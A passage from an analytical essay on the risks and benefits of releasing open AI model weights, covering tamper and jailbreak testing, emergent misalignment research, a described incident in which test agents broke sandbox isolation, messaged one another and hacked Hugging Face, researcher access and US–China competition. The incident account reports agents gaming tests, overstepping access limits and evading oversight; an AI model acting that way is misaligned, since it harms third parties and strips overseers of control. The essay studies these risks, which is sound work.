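- Filters have to work across many languages and types of media. Larger models may also learn more from each example, in which case a few missed documents could matter more.
- A model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, and nobody can yet predict when this will happen.
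- No method reliably erases knowledge from a finished model without either damaging it or giving way to further training.
- Testers do not know which attacks they need to try. Trying them all would cost too much, and a defence that stops one may fail against another.
- Developers lack a practical halfway house between an API and a download. One idea is to publish encrypted weights that work only with the developer's help, but current systems can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.
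- Hidden marks that identify a model often disappear when someone fine-tunes or compresses it, which makes altered copies hard to trace.

Developers have had little commercial reason to work on these problems. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. It mentioned some safety-related selection of training data for six families, a tampering test for one (gpt-oss), and tamper-resistant training for none. Companies may have done work they did not document, and the survey is over a year old.

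The research field is also small. Stephen Casper is an author of *TamperBench*, *Deep Ignorance* and the list of open problems, so these are not three independent opinions. Roland and colleagues, who did not write any of the three, reached similar conclusions about filtering, although they used a weaker attack.

### Closed models fail too

Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Anyone who steals a closed model's weights also escapes the developer's controls as completely as someone who downloads an open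 model.

This weakens any argument that treats closed models as safe. The remaining difference is what a developer can do after something goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

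The benefit of being able to repair a closed model depends on how quickly the developer makes repairs. Suppose that attackers need 20 days to find a new jailbreak and the developer needs 10 days to notice and block it. The model is then vulnerable for a third of the time. If the developer takes 60 days, it is vulnerable for three-quarters of the time. An open-weight model is permanently vulnerable once someone has published a version without refusals. A company that is slow to block jailbreaks in its closed model could therefore do little better than one that publishes its weights.

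Repairs also protect against some attackers more than others. A hacking gang that uses a model every day loses its tool when the developer blocks the jailbreak. But someone who needs answers to only a few questions about a pathogen may get them all in one afternoon, before the developer has blocked anything. In biology, a closed developer therefore has to rely more on preventing the first successful jailbreak, or on detecting it and alerting the authorities.

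### What a pre-release test has to include

A developer that cannot repair a model after release has to find out beforehand what others could turn it into. The experiments so far suggest that a credible test should meet these conditions:

1. Testers remove the refusals and then measure what the model can do on realistic tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.
2. They try several kinds of tampering with many different settings, and check that the altered model has kept its general abilities.
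3. They train the model on specialist material, with a budget that matches the strongest attacker the developer is worried about. The report gives this budget in money, computing power and data.
4. They let the model use search engines, relevant documents and agent software, since a model that lacks knowledge may still be able to look it up.
5. They run the same tests on existing open-weight and closed models, preferably after equally thorough tampering, to estimate the marginal risk.
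6. Outside testers get full access to the weights and enough time to try attacks that the developer did not think of.
7. The developer states in advance which results would stop or delay the release.

Tse and colleagues recommend most of these measures in some form. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training data, later training, design, tools or form of release. For example, a thorough test of GLM-5.2 in June would not have been enough to clear GLM-5.3 in August.

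Even a test that meets all seven conditions covers only the attacks its testers tried, so its result is best read as a measure of how much of those attacks the safeguards withstood. A government or a rival laboratory can check the claim that "the safeguards survived 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens" and compare it with an attacker's means, which it cannot do with "the model is tamper-resistant."

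A weak test often relies on the refusal rate of the unaltered model. It may also stop an attack after a few dozen steps, or try only one method with its standard settings. A developer's claim that it filtered its training data is also weak evidence if the developer doesn't say how much it removed or how it checked the result.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from offers four answers to each question, and always choosing the longest one gives a score of 46%. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. Without such corrections, a developer could mistake good guessing for dangerous knowledge, or fail to notice that a safeguard had removed the knowledge because the model could still guess well.

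## Weighing the risk from misaligned models

The tests described so far measure how much a model could help someone who wants to do harm. A misaligned model can do harm that nobody wanted, because it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Those aims need not be sinister. For example, a model told to pass a test might break into the computer that holds the answers. Vetting customers is a sensible precaution against terrorists but does little about misalignment, because a misaligned model can do harm even when its user is a hospital with good intentions.

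To cause a disaster, a misaligned model also needs the ability to do serious damage, access to something it can damage, and enough time before anyone stops it. Publishing a model's weights does not itself change the model's aims, but it lets other people change them through further training, puts the model in more places, and makes it harder to stop.

### How publication could make misalignment worse

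Nobody can recall published weights, and how much this matters depends on the flaw. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a flawed model and 95% of them install the corrected version, leaving 500 flawed copies. If the flawed model tends to give customers bad advice, the correction has removed about 95% of the harm. But if it tends to break into other computers and spread, 500 copies may be nearly as dangerous as 10,000.

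People who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes can also damage its alignment by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with models that refused almost every harmful request and trained them on 100 harmless examples. Some of the models then complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. A comparable amount of fine-tuning reduced a model's accuracy on science questions by only about 10%, so a company that checked only whether its model still worked might not notice the damage.

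The models had not lost the ability to recognise a harmful request. Guo and colleagues read off, at each layer, how strongly the model leaned towards words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer, and subtracted one from the other:

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word

In the original model, the margin became positive near the last layer, and the model refused. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. Because the refusal signal survived, a few safety examples were enough to restore the refusals. A company that checks for this damage can therefore repair it easily. A model without refusals is mainly a misuse problem, since it obeys bad instructions but has no aims of its own.

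Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones, is closer to the real worry. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to express a wish to harm people. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete sentences, including one about being betrayed by a trusted person. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

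GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both training runs. Those two models had more than 200 billion parameters each, which is a bad sign for frontier models as large as Kimi K3. But the models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

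*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, which is hard to reconcile with two out of 12. The choice of training data may explain much of the difference, as insecure code may be a weak trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments in which Qwen3-32B became misaligned about 42% of the time after training on medical data but never after training on insecure code.

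Fine-tuning causes this problem whether or not the weights are public, since customers can fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service. Publishing model weights lets many more people fine-tune them without supervision, but it also gives careful users better ways to prevent misalignment. With the open-weight models, Schreiber and Goldstein could save a copy every few training steps and go back to one from before the misalignment appeared. OpenAI's service did not give them such copies, so they trained GPT-4o more gently, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

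Flaws can also pass from a model to everything built on it. Tse and colleagues warn that many products based on a few open-weight models could fail in the same way at the same time. The evidence on how often flaws spread this way concerns security flaws, not misalignment. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable and found that only 136 of them (0.8%) had known fine-tuned descendants. There were 419 descendants in total, and a popular model can have dozens. A flaw in a closed model also reaches every product that uses the model, but the developer can correct it for everyone at once.

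### Why publication may add little

Tse and colleagues include accidental damage and inherited flaws in their framework, but they leave out loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They say there is no "substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, has an obvious interest in that judgement, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the subject in a similar way. It treats open weights mainly as a misuse problem and discusses loss of control in connection with AI companies that automate their own research.

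The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. If private copies of open-weight models were misbehaving, we might well not hear about it.

Scott Alexander gives a more substantial reason in *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He points out that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so open-weight developers are not about to ruin something the big companies have under control. If those companies learn to align their models, they should still be about six months ahead of open-weight developers. Their aligned AIs could use that time to warn people and prepare, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards. He also notes that people who download a model today can use it but cannot improve on it as a frontier laboratory could.

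If closed developers fail to solve alignment, the first misaligned model capable of a takeover will probably be one of theirs, and a ban on open weights would not prevent it. This is a strong point against treating open weights as the main source of the danger. But Alexander's argument leaves out the case where a closed developer notices that its model is misaligned and withholds it. Another company might publish an equally capable model with the same flaw some months later, perhaps without having looked for it, and the first developer's caution would only have delayed the danger.

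His six months roughly match the measured lags, but these say nothing about how long it takes to build defences against a hostile AI.

The risk also grows with the number of modified versions. If people made 400 versions of a model and each independently had a 1% chance of becoming badly misaligned, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. With today's models, the result would probably be an unpleasant chatbot or a failed business project. It would matter far more if the model could support itself on stolen computing power and resist attempts to shut it down. The misalignment argument for restricting weights is therefore weak for most current models but could become strong quite quickly as abilities improve.

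### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 a closed company had the kind of failure that critics of open weights fear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's tests of the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, inside computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another.

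OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found flaws in an internal service that supplied software, and used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, to look for help with the test. Many already had the correct answers but believed that a grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's grader did not check for cheating, so the attack did not improve their scores.

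No one had asked the agents to do any of this. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI blames a tendency to cheat, which its training had reinforced, as well as the agents' persistence on impossible tasks, their unauthorised communication and their readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face reported an attack by AI agents in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, but could not say which model was behind them. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand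 how serious this was.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". According to its first statement, it shut down the research model, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. It also paused part of the training of models it intended to release. By late August it had isolated its test computers more strictly and required automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning in tests of its most capable models. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

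Supporters of open weights can point out that keeping the weights secret did not keep the model under control. Only OpenAI had the research model's weights, and it employed a security team, yet it learned of the attack after the victim did. A rule against publishing weights would have changed nothing, because OpenAI had no plans to publish them. Rules for testing inside AI companies would address this danger more directly.

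But two details favour keeping the weights of such a model private. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could lock the model away. OpenAI also found in later tests that a model's tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. The weights include neither the instructions nor the software, so someone running a downloaded copy might leave them out. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding, and it had failed to use those protections itself. Still, the finding suggests that a model's good behaviour can depend heavily on how people run it.

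Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate this same breach because commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Running the model on its own machines, it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later gave it access to models with fewer restrictions, though this access would have been more useful before the attack.

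### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders can learn a lot about a closed model by asking it questions, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no current closed model that lets them see its internal states. Open weights let researchers see these states and calculate how likely the model was to give any other answer. This is enough for many questions in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. To find out where a behaviour came from, researchers often also need the training data and copies of the model saved during training, which most open-weight developers keep private.

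*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) is an example of safety research that would be impossible through an ordinary API. It asked whether training on a narrow task creates a bad character or awakens one that the model already has. The model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, h, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A few directions in that space turned out to be common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular arrows of length one along these directions, then

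h′ = h − UUᵀh

is the same internal state with that part removed. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Together these results are good evidence that the directions help cause the bad behaviour and were there beforehand. They also suggest a way to prevent it, though a method that works in one set of experiments may not work on a frontier model.

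An experiment like this needs the weights of a suitable model, but not necessarily the newest one. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Nobody can take those weights back. Restrictions on future releases would hurt this research most where a problem appears only in stronger models. Outsiders cannot use R1 to study the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they may also draw the wrong conclusions about emergent misalignment from small models if Schreiber and Goldstein are right about the effect of model size.

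### Supervised access instead of a download

A developer could let researchers examine a model's internal states without giving them a copy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses giving researchers special APIs that leave the weights on the developer's servers, or having them work on the developer's premises. Researchers who see enough of a model's internal calculations may still be able to reconstruct parts of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also suggests letting approved researchers download models too dangerous for general release. Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within days.

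The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how supervised access can work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents had done and thought, which a download of the weights would not have included. It also gave them enough free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records.

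However, they worked under conditions that an independent scientist would find uncomfortable. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent, and it probably is one for investigating an accident, but it did not let them test a theory by changing the model.

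METR wants future investigators to have more access, so that they can search the training data for similar incidents and test the effect of removing parts of that data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An AI company could allow this without publishing anything. If it also let outsiders alter the model's internal states and fine-tune the model on its servers, they could do most of the research that now requires downloading the weights.

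The harder problem, which *Beyond Release* (2025) notes, is deciding which researchers qualify for access to a closed model. A company can easily approve a well-known safety organisation. It is harder to judge a graduate student with an unusual idea, a scientist at a small university abroad or a critic who hopes to prove the company wrong, and the company has little reason to try. Rules based on nationality would exclude others. Guo and colleagues, for instance, work at universities in the United States, China and Singapore, and their project might not have passed a security check. Schreiber and Goldstein did not need a company's approval to test 12 open-weight models, or to report that most of them did not behave as the original GPT-4o experiment had led people to fear.

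## Judging the case for keeping frontier AI from authoritarian states

Excluding researchers by nationality does little against a misaligned model or a home-grown terrorist, but it makes more sense if the danger is a foreign government. The fear is that an authoritarian state with the best AI could dominate other countries or crush all dissent at home, and that nobody could undo this later.

### The argument and its authors

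Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the starkest version of this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. Lawfare pointed out that he had money at stake, since he was raising an investment fund based on his forecast.

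A few months later, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use its AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its rivals found it better to join than to compete. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

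In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that AI could make one state dominant, but they think it would be a mistake for a state to seek dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which describes how an autocracy could use drone swarms, surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy.

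These texts combine three claims that need separate evidence:

- AI can give one state lasting military superiority.
- AI makes repression cheap and very hard to overthrow.
- A small lead in AI can become permanent, because AI speeds up AI research.

Some of them could be true without the others. Amodei himself points out that several powers could balance one another militarily while each repressed its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

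### Would better AI win a war?

Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was the world's fourth-largest and had plenty of time to dig in, yet an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

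The war shows that better technology can defeat a large army, but it is a single case. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, whereas China has hundreds.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its conventional forces, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that fear, perhaps because its sensors could find every submarine and mobile launcher. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably bring the stronger kind. Amodei says only that nobody can be sure nuclear deterrence would hold. He adds that surveillance and propaganda might let one country take over another without a nuclear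 response seeming appropriate at any point.

A disarming first strike has to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear launchers at once. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, the probability of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 launchers it is 5%. The chances might not be independent, since a new kind of sensor could reveal every launcher together, but the attacker would still be risking its survival on a system that nobody had tried in a nuclear war.

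American intelligence agencies make more modest claims. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) expects AI to have a "significant impact on national security". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the agencies also note that armed forces already use AI in combat and name China as the most capable competitor. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei quotes the assessment's finding that other powers' progress in AI is "challenging" American advantages. This supports his view that the competition is serious. But the assessment deals mainly with threats over the coming year, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone could win permanently.

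### What the Chinese army does with open-weight models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, clearly wants AI. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that involved DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that one military unit wanted a cyber range that worked with DeepSeek and could carry out "intelligent attack". *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes Tianji, a language model for planning missions and allocating forces. Its 130-billion-parameter version appears to need only six Huawei chips.

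Procurement documents are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it can do. The PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so those that name DeepSeek are a tiny fraction. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees. In February 2026 the PLA banned the company from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

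Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that DeepSeek's design uses about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class, and others value it because it runs on Chinese chips. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy object that DeepSeek R1 is too large for small drones. Cheung and Lau also found complaints that the models sometimes assign targets too aggressively and that test samples were too small to inspire confidence. Some Chinese analysts worry that an enemy who can study an openly published model may find ways to manipulate it. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective.

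Most of this involves Chinese models, which American rules on publishing weights cannot affect. But American weights have helped the PLA too. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted Meta's Llama to answer military questions. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the foreign models used in the PLA's intelligence tools very likely include some from Meta and OpenAI. Many Chinese developers also built their first models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Now that China has strong models of its own, another American release would help the PLA mainly where it outperformed them.

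### Repression does not need the best model

The best evidence on repression comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, who studied facial recognition in China. They could not simply compare unrest in places with more and less AI, because local police bought more of it after unrest. Instead they used the weather. People are more likely to protest in some conditions than in others, and the police cannot choose the weather. From 18 weather measures, and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China, Beraja and colleagues predicted how much unrest each prefecture would have in each quarter. They then checked whether police AI weakened the link between this prediction and actual unrest:

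effect of protest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

AI here means the police's accumulated AI purchases, measured in standard deviations above the average. In prefectures one standard deviation above average, protest-prone weather had about a quarter less effect. Where police had also bought surveillance cameras, the weather's effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, nor did AI bought by other parts of local government, which makes it more likely that police AI was responsible. The one-quarter estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from almost no reduction to about half.

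Repression also helped the AI industry. Two years after their first police contract in a restive area, companies were producing about 49% more software, including software for ordinary customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. This counts against the view that autocracy stifles innovation in AI.

But fewer protests in one quarter do not show that a regime will last longer, and Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI. The claim that AI makes repression durable depends instead on the fact that dictators need people to carry out their orders. Amodei points out that people are sometimes unwilling to be cruel enough, and an AI police force would have no such limits. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient robot army would end coups and popular rebellions.

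Chinese policing is still far from this. An article in the *Journal of Guangzhou Police College* describes DeepSeek as part of a "new-type public security combat power", but Cheung and Lau found that most police applications were pilots and that officers used the model mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Still, there are signs of a shift. Police forces that bought facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

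Facial recognition does not require a frontier language model, and neither does much of the surveillance that Amodei fears. Suppose a government wants to screen everything that a billion people write, at 2,000 tokens per person per day. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens, a small model could process it all for $200,000 a day. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a government willing to harass innocent people can tolerate mistakes. Keeping the newest weights from such a government for several months would therefore do little to protect its citizens.

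### Can a lead of months become permanent?

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together made progress only ten times faster than today's researchers, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Amodei fears that a country in this position could use each generation of AI to build the next and become very difficult to catch.

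If a country is τ years ahead and AI makes progress s times faster, its lead equals s × τ years of progress at the old speed. The table assumes that military technology speeds up as much as AI research, which favors the argument because people still have to build and test weapons.

| Speed-up | Value of a six-month lead | Lead needed to be 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 20 years |
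| 10 times | 5 years | 2 years |
| 40 times | 20 years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | About 10 weeks |

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War therefore fits a tenfold speed-up and a lead of two or three years. He also thinks a lead of just months could be decisive, but that would require a much larger speed-up or a weapon that needs no factory, most obviously hacking.

Even a huge lead isn't automatically permanent. If the follower goes through the same stages six months later, it stays six months behind, but the gap in ability shrinks when progress slows. For the lead to last, the leader must either have an advantage that keeps growing, such as many more chips, or use its temporary superiority to stop the follower by sabotage, coercion or war. So whether a lead becomes permanent depends partly on what the leader is prepared to do, and this applies to a coalition of democracies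 that wants a permanent lead as much as it does to China.

So far, followers have kept up. According to Amodei, AI was already writing nearly all the code of some engineers at Anthropic by January 2026, yet the UK AI Security Institute's July figures showed that open-weight models' lag in cyber skills had shortened. This is only weak evidence against a future runaway lead, because the figures leave out models that companies use only internally, and some of the catching up depended on distillation, which a determined leader might prevent.

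### Rules on publication cannot reach a secret model

Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that governments should restrict the publication of weights, because a state that wants a decisive weapon will train it in secret and publish nothing. Amodei accepted in July that openness is irrelevant to this danger. He gave the example of a model that only the PLA and China's Ministry of State Security receive, for use in drones and surveillance.

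It can even be reassuring when a rival publishes a model. If Moonshot published the most powerful model tomorrow, the Pentagon could download it the same day. China might still benefit from having had the model first, but not from being the only country with it. It would be more worrying if Chinese developers stopped publishing as they pulled ahead. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

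Openness matters when the best model is American, because publishing its weights would give the PLA the model for free. But that reason to withhold the weights lasts only until China has an equally good model, which on current estimates would take some months. It also doesn't apply to American models already behind the best Chinese ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats these dangers separately. It proposes protecting weights to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on the threat of sabotage to stop China from seizing a monopoly on power.

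### Does denial feed a race?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and argues that it would damage America's own security. He expects both sides to cut corners on safety to win, until one of them builds something that neither can control.

Hendrycks and colleagues share much of this worry, although they want the United States to stay competitive. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said he would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials who believe they must either race or lose to a rival might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. China could also watch a giant American project by satellite and attack it before it succeeded.

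The entente plan also gives the Chinese government a special reason for alarm. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* points out that the coalition would use its AI to defeat censorship in autocracies and help democratise them. The Communist Party would presumably see this as an attempt to remove it from power.

Aschenbrenner replies that a lead makes safety possible. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to check that its AI is safe, but a country only two months ahead cannot. This is a good answer if the leader would stop. But if the American lead is about six months, a six-month pause would use up all of it, and officials who had justified the project by the need to stay ahead would find it hard to order that pause.

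The objection applies much more to some measures than to others. Building AI as fast as possible and seeking military superiority both threaten a rival directly, and Beijing may see cutting off its chips as a similar threat. Withholding weights is much milder and does not require anybody to build AI faster, so it is probably one of the least provocative parts of the strategy. It is also one of the least powerful, because the lag is so short.

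### The best model or the widest use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the country with the best technology necessarily becomes the most powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies such as electricity strengthen a country when they spread throughout its economy. This takes decades and depends more on many ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant laboratories. Around 1900, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more from spreading new manufacturing methods across many industries.

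Chinese officials seem to think similarly. The House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who describe a plan to combine cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users depend on Chinese technology. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) describes how this can sustain itself, as more users lead to more improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026 developers had made over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. An American company that withheld its weights would not slow this process and might leave more of the market to Qwen.

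Hendrycks and colleagues also expect national strength to depend partly on how successfully a country adopts AI. A lead in AI does little for an army that cannot use the leading models, and the United States has had trouble with adoption. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Washington classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which effectively ended the government's work with one of the country's leading developers.

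Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence does not have to spread slowly. He thinks the first few systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone, before they were widely used. Ding's history cannot rule this out, because electricity, unlike superintelligence, could not carry out research. His history is probably a better guide to the models available now, which companies and armies still have to fit into their work.

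### Which governments count as authoritarian?

The entente strategy divides the world into democracies that should have powerful AI and autocracies that should not. An essay in the magazine Current Affairs calls this "shockingly simplistic" and accuses Amodei of giving terrible power to an American military that had just invaded another country. The Decoder reports that other critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a company that helps the US government track migrants.

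Amodei concedes more than this criticism suggests, since his list of those who might abuse AI starts with the Chinese Communist Party but also includes democracies and AI companies like his own. He compares AI in a democracy's hands to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would therefore forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. Aschenbrenner trusts open societies because they can correct their mistakes. He does not claim that Americans have better values, and writes that he doesn't know what the right values are. The ability to correct mistakes is a better reason for trust than national virtue, but it holds only while courts, voters and journalists can still restrain the people who control the AI.

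A harder problem is that the two main fears, military domination and repression, apply to different countries. Only China has a realistic chance of overtaking the United States, so a policy against military domination can concentrate on China. Repression is possible anywhere a government can run a good model. Amodei notes that several undemocratic countries have large data centres, often built by companies from democracies, but he worries less about them because they cannot advance the frontier. That makes sense if the danger is conquest, but a government doesn't need to advance the frontier to use AI for repression. If the aim is to prevent repression, a policy that denies AI to China while selling it to other autocracies is selective in just the way the critics say.

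### Cooperation between rivals

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it and, if a few months' lead might be decisive, each would expect the other to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues are equally doubtful about a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could check whether they had stopped. Amodei is generally sceptical, but he makes an exception for biological weapons, which dictatorships also fear. He also says the mandatory safety testing he proposed in July must be global to be effective, so it needs China's help.

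The meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026 give this exception some support. Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that they were expected to discuss AI safety in September. According to Axios, the United States afterwards announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that when the two met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement sets a limit that anyone could check.

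A limit on publishing dangerous weights would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has posted a model. Inspectors would find it much harder to learn what an army had trained for its own use. The two governments are therefore more likely to agree on limits for models that could help terrorists than for the secret military models that worry Amodei most.

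## Checking whether withheld capabilities reach a rival state anyway

Withholding American weights preserves a lead only while a rival has no other way to get the same abilities. A determined state can steal the weights, train its own model on a closed model's answers, obtain chips the United States does not want it to have, or do the research itself.

### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts to list 38 ways of stealing a model, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and storming the building. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The report also defines five security levels, based on which attackers each should stop.

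| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
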